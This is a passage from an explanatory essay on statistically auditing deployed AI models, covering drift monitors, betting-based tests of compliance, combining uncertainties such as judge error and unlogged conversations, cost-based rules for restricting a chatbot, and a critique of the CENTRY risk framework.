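Randomising treatment helped only in some settings. It sped up detection when the risk rose for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the risk rose for patients without follow-up, because randomisation left fewer patients without follow-up than clinicians did on their own. It made little difference to the monitors that checked for extreme predictions. For this model, Feng and colleagues suggest using that criterion with ordinary records, so the hospital would not need to randomise treatment. The advice depends on clinicians having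 no unrecorded reasons for their choices, and the simulations did not test what happens if they do.

### When trust delays the alarm

A hospital can avoid estimating treatment effects by monitoring only patients who receive standard care, since the model's alerts have not changed their outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show that this can work if the monitor checks outcomes at each level of predicted risk. The method also requires either that clinicians have no hidden reasons for choosing whom to treat or that the bias from those reasons stays constant over time.

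Clinicians who trust the model too much can deprive such a monitor of the data it needs. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who ignored the model, clinicians who treated patients at the same rate as the predicted risk, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent. Over-trust substantially delayed detection when the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the errors grew equally at both ends of the risk scale.

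Suppose 200 high-risk patients arrive each month. If clinicians give half of them standard care, the monitor gets 100 useful outcomes a month, but if only 4 receive it, collecting 100 takes just over two years. Feng and colleagues suggest warning staff against relying too much on the model, or keeping a hold-out set where that is ethical.

Retraining also delayed alarms in the simulations, by a median of 80 observations after a large change. After a small change, it cut the share of runs with an alarm to less than half. This is a good sign if the retrained model has recovered before the monitor gathers enough evidence to raise an alarm. The operator should confirm the recovery on separate data, because this method cannot safely use the same outcomes for both retraining and monitoring.

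### What silence means

All these alarms test the assumption that the model complies, or has not got worse, so the absence of an alarm may mean only that there is not enough evidence yet. If a chatbot's true harm rate is 0.6 per cent and the limit is 0.5 per cent, even a bettor with the best fixed stake needs about 32,000 labelled conversations on average to reach £20. An operator who labels 500 a month would wait more than five years.

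A monitor that compares a model with its own past is even less informative about compliance. If a hiring tool's selection ratio was 0.7 at release and is still 0.7, the monitor should not raise an alarm, because the tool has not deteriorated, even though it has violated the 0.8 minimum all along.

Showing compliance requires the opposite bet. Timans and colleagues describe a bettor who gains when the model's losses are below the limit, so her wealth is evidence that the model complies. With a limit of 0.5 per cent and the largest possible stake, she reaches £20 after 598 harmless conversations in a row, almost exactly the number the rule of three gives. But one harmful conversation would leave her with nothing. With about half that stake, a harmful conversation halves her wealth, and she needs about 3,900 conversations on average to reach £20 if the true rate is 0.25 per cent.

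Timans and colleagues' version of this test works only if the harm rate does not change. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also starts by assuming that a model is unsafe at a given setting, and it certifies the setting only when a bettor has won enough by betting against that assumption. Its guarantee against false certificates requires that a setting, once safe, stays safe during the period in question.

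An operator can run both bettors at once. If the doubter reaches £20, the operator has evidence of a violation, and if her opponent does, the operator has evidence of compliance. Until one of them reaches £20, the verdict is undetermined.

Both bettors can bet only on what the records contain. If harm rises while users adopt slang that the judge misses, the number of flags can stay the same, as in the earlier example of teenagers' code words. A monitor that relies on those flags will not raise an alarm, and its false-alarm guarantee will still hold.

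## Combining the uncertainties and deciding what to do

When the verdict is undetermined, the operator still has to decide whether to restrict the model or leave it in use. To choose well, the operator needs an estimate that accounts for every known source of error and a rule for turning it into an action. In the earlier chatbot example, the operator promised that at most 0.5 per cent of conversations would be harmful. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the estimated harmful rate was 0.25 per cent, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points and a 27 per cent risk of violation.

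### Drawing every uncertain input together

That standard error came from a formula with three inputs: the flag rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Formulas become unwieldy once the auditor adds missing logs, guessed groups or a second judge. Simulation copes with any number of inputs:

1. Draw a plausible value for each uncertain input from its posterior distribution.
2. Recompute the harmful rate from these values.
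3. Discard the result if it is impossible, such as a negative rate.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count the share of the remaining results that exceed the limit.

Three draws might look like this:

| Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 78% | 99.2% | 0.58% | Violation |
| 1.15% | 83% | 98.9% | 0.06% | Compliance |
| 1.20% | 80% | 98.7% | −0.13% | Discarded |

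Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the normal distribution (27 per cent) rather than the counts (24 per cent), because anyone can check them against a standard table. About a fifth of the draws are negative, a sign that the judge's noise is as large as the rate the judge is supposed to measure.

Other errors are added at the step of the calculation they affect. Suppose the 10,000 conversations came from 1,000 recruited users with ten each, and the correlation between conversations from the same user is 0.3. The variance of the estimated flag rate is then multiplied by the design effect of 3.7, and the risk rises from 27 to 35 per cent.

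### Uncertainty that more data cannot reduce

Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to reason about uncertainty in both the data and the evaluation process. Larger samples reduce the sampling error in the flag rate and in the judge's error rates, but they don't reduce doubts about the assumptions.

Suppose the operator has no logs for a fifth of conversations. People who avoid logging may use the chatbot differently, so the unlogged conversations may be harmful k times as often as the logged ones. If p is the harmful rate in the logs, the overall rate is

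0.8 × p + 0.2 × k × p.

With k = 3, this is 1.4p, so the chatbot breaks its limit whenever p is above 0.36 per cent. The risk of violation rises from 27 to 47 per cent, although the records are the same. The last column below repeats the calculation with the judge's specificity measured on 20,000 harmless cases instead of 2,000, assuming the estimates stay the same.

| Harm in unlogged conversations, compared with logged ones | Risk now | Risk with 20,000 harmless cases |
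|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1% |
| The same | 27% | 7% |
| 3 times as high | 47% | 28% |
| 6 times as high | 64% | 54% |
| 10 times as high | 75% | 72% |

The extra labels help greatly if the unlogged conversations resemble the rest, but barely help if they are ten times as harmful. If labels and logged conversations were unlimited and the estimate stayed at 0.25 per cent, the only remaining question would be whether the unlogged conversations are more than 5.9 times as harmful as the rest (k > 5.9).

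The value of k at which the conclusion changes is its *tipping point*, like the breakdown level in the loan example. With present data and thresholds of 5 and 95 per cent, the verdict is undetermined even if all the unlogged conversations are harmless, and it becomes "shown to violate" only if they are about 57 times as harmful as the others. Defending the undetermined verdict therefore doesn't require knowing the exact value of k.

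The wording of the rule affects the risk more than the missing logs do, so an auditor who spent the whole budget on the logs would be working on the smaller problem. Under the strict reading described earlier, the estimated rate rises to 0.86 per cent and the risk is 93 per cent. If the unlogged conversations are also three times as harmful, the risk reaches 98 per cent.

The auditor can also give k a probability distribution and draw it along with everything else. If 1, 3 and 6 are equally likely, the risk is 46 per cent. This is useful when there is evidence about k, such as an earlier study of unlogged use. Without such evidence, the 46 per cent mostly reflects the auditor's choice of those three numbers, and reporting a separate row for each value of k is more honest.

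### Which data to buy

Collecting more data is worthwhile only where it reduces the largest error. Each option below for collecting more data assumes that every conversation is logged and that the new data would give the same estimates as the old.

| Purchase | Standard error (percentage points) | Risk of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 27% |
| 100 more harmful cases for testing the judge | 0.31 | 27% |
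| 10,000 more conversations for the judge to label | 0.30 | 25% |
| 18,000 more harmless cases for testing the judge | 0.16 | 7% |
| 2,000 random conversations, read by people | 0.11 | 7% (from the counts) |

Lee and colleagues derive the best way to split a labelling budget between the two kinds of test case. For this judge, the ratio is about 98 harmless cases to each harmful one. They suggest estimating the ratio from a small pilot, such as 10 cases of each kind, but that is too few here. A judge with a specificity of 99 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 10 harmless cases, so the pilot would give almost no information about the error that matters most.

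For the last row, a bell curve would give a risk of about 1 per cent, but the bell curve is unreliable when the sample contains only 5 harmful conversations. Even at a risk of 7 per cent, reading random conversations is the better choice. Someone has to read 18,000 conversations to confirm that they are harmless, and if these are drawn at random from the period under audit, they give the harmful rate directly, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. Using harmless test cases makes sense mainly when they already exist. Shen and colleagues also suggest saving effort by assigning more human labels to the groups of cases where the judge is least certain.

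None of these purchases would provide information about unlogged conversations. If its privacy promises allow it, the operator could run the judge on 10,000 of them as they happen and keep only the number of flags. The expected number is 120 if unlogged conversations are harmful as often as logged ones, and 160 if they are harmful three times as often. The difference of 40 is about 2.4 standard errors. The comparison works without knowing the judge's specificity, as long as it is the same for logged and unlogged conversations.

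### When to restrict the model

Let r be the risk of violation, C1 the cost of restricting a model that complies, and C2 the cost of leaving a violating one in use. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of r × C2. Restricting is cheaper when

r > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If C2 is four times C1, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. The chatbot's current risk is 27 per cent, so the operator should restrict it even though the evidence does not show a violation.

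A milder remedy has a lower threshold. If sending conversations about self-harm to human staff would end the violation at a tenth of the cost of a full restriction, the threshold for doing that is 1/(1 + 40), or 2.4 per cent. The rule also treats a harmful rate of 0.51 per cent the same as one of 5 per cent. Where the size of the breach matters, the operator can assign each action a cost in each simulated draw and choose the action with the lowest average cost.

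The tipping point for this decision differs from the one for the verdict. With present data, the risk is above 20 per cent unless the unlogged conversations are less than 0.4 times as harmful as the logged ones. With 20,000 harmless cases, the risk would be below 20 per cent unless the unlogged conversations were more than 2.3 times as harmful. The decision to restrict the chatbot is secure now, but with better labels it would depend on how harmful the unlogged conversations are.

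Metrologists apply the same idea by moving the pass mark. Under ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which OIML also publishes, inspectors choose *acceptance limits* for the measured value that balance the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones. At the 20 per cent threshold, the chatbot passes only if its corrected rate is 0.16 per cent or less. With 20,000 harmless cases, the pass mark rises to 0.36 per cent. Simple acceptance, which passes anything measured below 0.5 per cent, would pass a chatbot measured at 0.49 per cent, even though it is about as likely as not to exceed the limit. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, warns that simple acceptance on its own is not a valid decision rule.

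Before adopting a rule, the operator can calculate how often it would restrict chatbots whose true rates are known:

| True harmful rate | Restricted with present data | Restricted with 20,000 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 61% | 25% |
| 0.5% (at the limit) | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With the present data, the operator would restrict almost a third of harmless chatbots. These mistakes would happen because the measurement is poor and the potential harm is severe.

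The same costs can be used to estimate what new data is worth. Suppose C1 is £100,000 and C2 is £400,000. Without more data, restricting has an expected cost of about £73,000 and doing nothing about £109,000. The 7 per cent risk in the purchase table is only one possible result of buying 18,000 more labelled harmless cases, because the new data may also raise the estimate. Averaged over all possible results, the risk after the purchase is still 27 per cent. But the operator can choose the action after seeing the result, which lowers the expected cost to about £33,000. The labels are therefore worth roughly £40,000, or £2.20 each. Running the judge on another 10,000 conversations is worth about £4,000.

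### Costs or fixed confidence levels

A regulator may prefer to set one confidence level, such as 95 per cent, for every company. Any such level implies a ratio between the harms of wrongly restricting a compliant model and leaving a violating one in use. Acting only when the probability of a violation exceeds 95 per cent makes sense if the first error is 19 times as harmful as the second. Requiring a probability below 5 per cent before release implies the opposite ratio.

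Fixed levels have advantages. Companies know in advance what they must show, similar cases get similar treatment, and nobody can sway the decision by inflating an estimate of lost revenue. The last advantage matters because the operator bears most of C1 while its users bear most of C2, so an operator who sets both costs will tend to find that restriction is rarely worthwhile.

The argument for a cost rule is that violations and the responses to them differ in severity. Shutting down a service should require more certainty than adding a warning label, and a regulator should tolerate less doubt about instructions for self-harm than about rude replies. With a fixed level of certainty, a regulator can also do nothing in the wide undetermined range except ask for more data while the model stays in use.

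Drug regulation offers a precedent for allowing both. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* describes draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with three ways to define a trial's success. A company can choose a criterion that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 2.5 per cent, set a threshold for the posterior probability of benefit, or weigh benefits against risks. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a company that uses a purely Bayesian design must agree with the agency on the trial's operating characteristics, which are its expected rates of right and wrong conclusions, like those in the table of restricted chatbots.

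AI regulators could combine the approaches by deciding for themselves how heavily to weigh each class of harm and publishing the resulting thresholds. Companies would then have fixed thresholds to meet, and the public could dispute the judgements behind them.

### Treating risk as a hidden state

The draws so far describe one period. A more ambitious approach treats risk as a hidden state that changes over time and updates a probability distribution for it after every interaction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a complete system of this kind, which also acts on its estimates. It defines risk as the expected amount of harm rather than the probability that a model breaks a limit.

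CENTRY uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It represents the situation with one fast-changing hidden state for the course of the interaction and three slow ones for risks from the model's data, its hardware and the model itself. In each cycle, it predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, infers the hidden states and converts each slow state into a risk rating from 0 to 1. If a rating exceeds its threshold, CENTRY changes the corresponding component, such as by removing a data source, limiting computation or switching to a safer model. It then updates its own parameters.

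The paper proves 28 theorems and states that they all depend on its assumptions. The main safety guarantee keeps all three risks within budget over a chosen number of steps, with a chosen probability. It requires estimated probabilities of violation that are accurate to within a known margin, and an available intervention that brings those estimates low enough. These requirements are hard to meet. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of failure over 100 steps, split evenly across three components, leaves 0.017 per cent for each component at each step. By the rule of three, showing that a single probability is that low would take about 18,000 cases with known outcomes and no violations, and nobody directly observes the component risks.

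Other guarantees assume much of what an auditor would want to know. The bound on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk applies to a filter that uses the correct new drift from the moment of the change. The theorem that ratings converge to the true risks assumes that the inferred states converge to the true states. Another theorem gives the success rate above which interventions lower expected risk. For example, if a successful intervention cuts total risk by 2 units, and risk can otherwise grow by 3, interventions must succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't provide a way to estimate how often they succeed.

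Banerjee and Raju illustrate CENTRY with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies that no special review is needed. CENTRY had given a confident, unsourced answer like this a probability of 4 per cent, so it flags the reply as surprising. It rates the data risk at 0.977, far above the threshold of 0.3. It then disables a dubious source and requires two approved sources to agree, and the forecast risk rating falls to 0.02.

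Every number in that example rests on assumptions. The 0.977 follows from a hidden state with an assumed mean of 0.50 and standard deviation of 0.25. With a standard deviation of 1, the rating would be 0.69 and CENTRY would choose a milder intervention. The fall to 0.02 follows from an assumed effect of the intervention. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it doesn't show that they work, and Banerjee and Raju say they have not yet validated the framework experimentally.

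An auditor generally cannot identify the causes of risk from behaviour alone. Suppose the rate of harmful replies rises by 0.6 percentage points, and worse data, a worse model or both could have caused it. Any split that adds up to 0.6 fits the records equally well, however long they are, so the estimated split depends on the auditor's priors. If the auditor is equally uncertain about both causes, the estimate is 0.3 points each. If the prior for the data's contribution has twice the standard deviation of the prior for the model's, the estimate is 0.48 points for the data and 0.12 for the model.

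Banerjee and Raju accept this limit. They call their division of risk operational and say that behaviour does not uniquely determine it. Their theorem on identifying causes requires each component to leave a distinguishable trace in the observations. Even when the traces do not overlap, their bound guarantees 95 per cent correct attribution only for a shift more than six times as large as the noise. They therefore propose training CENTRY on past cases in which experiments or investigations established the cause. An operator can run such an experiment by removing the suspect data source for a random half of conversations. If harm falls by 0.6 points in that half, the source was responsible.

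Simpler hidden-state models can be useful now, for example to track a chatbot's harmful rate from week to week, but they need the same care with shared errors. Suppose each week's estimate has a standard error of 0.31 points and the true rate typically drifts by 0.05 points a week. Every estimate uses the same specificity, measured on the same 2,000 harmless cases, so the error in that specificity does not average out over time. The long-run standard error is therefore about 0.29 points, whereas the paper's formula for a single hidden quantity would give 0.12, assuming independent weekly errors. A simulation can account for the shared error by drawing the specificity once and using it for every week.

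### Is a single number too precise?

A critic could fairly object that nobody knows enough to justify a figure of 27 per cent. It becomes 24 per cent if counts replace bell curves, 47 per cent under an assumption about unlogged users, and 93 per cent with a stricter reviewer. A regulator or newspaper will quote the 27 per cent and leave out the conditions it depends on.

However, the decision still requires a number, even if it is left out. An operator who keeps the chatbot in use has in effect judged the risk to be below some threshold, and that judgement is harder to challenge if it is unstated. The decision may also be clear even when the number is uncertain. The risks of 24, 27, 47 and 93 per cent all support restricting the chatbot because they are above the 20 per cent threshold.

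The objection holds when reasonable assumptions give risks on both sides of the threshold. This would happen after the purchase of 18,000 harmless cases, when the risks would be 7 and 28 per cent. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. The auditor should say that the decision depends on whether unlogged conversations are more than 2.3 times as harmful as logged ones, and leave the decision-maker to judge that or pay to find out. Rounding the risks also helps, because no decision should depend on the difference between 27 and 28 per cent.

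### What a report must state

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that strong audits are clear about their scope, thresholds and sampling limits, and that weak methods give the audited company room to dispute the findings. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) asks companies to justify their priors before the trial, show how the priors affect the results and document their assumptions. For the chatbot, another auditor would need the following:

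| Item | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Constraint | At most 0.5% of conversations harmful, with the dates, the users covered and the reviewers' written guide |
| Judge | Model version, full instructions and dates of use |
| Counts | 120 flags in 10,000 conversations; 80 in 100 harmful cases; 20 in 2,000 harmless cases |
| Sampling | How the auditor chose each set, the number of users in it, and any exclusions |
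| Missing data | A fifth of conversations unlogged |
| Calculation | Priors, treatment of impossible draws, number of draws, code and random seed |
| Result | 0.25%, standard error 0.31 points, risk of violation 27% |
| Other assumptions | 47% if unlogged conversations are three times as harmful; 93% under the strict reading |
| Tipping point | Restriction is no longer justified if unlogged conversations are less than 0.4 times as harmful |
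| Decision rule | Restrict above 20%, because C2 is four times C1; who set the costs, and when |

The counts matter most because another auditor can apply different priors or costs to them but cannot recover them from a percentage. The date of the decision rule matters too, because an operator who sets the costs after seeing the risk can choose them to justify either action. With 10,000 draws, the 27 per cent estimate has a random simulation error of about half a percentage point, so a second auditor who gets 26 or 28 per cent has reproduced the result.
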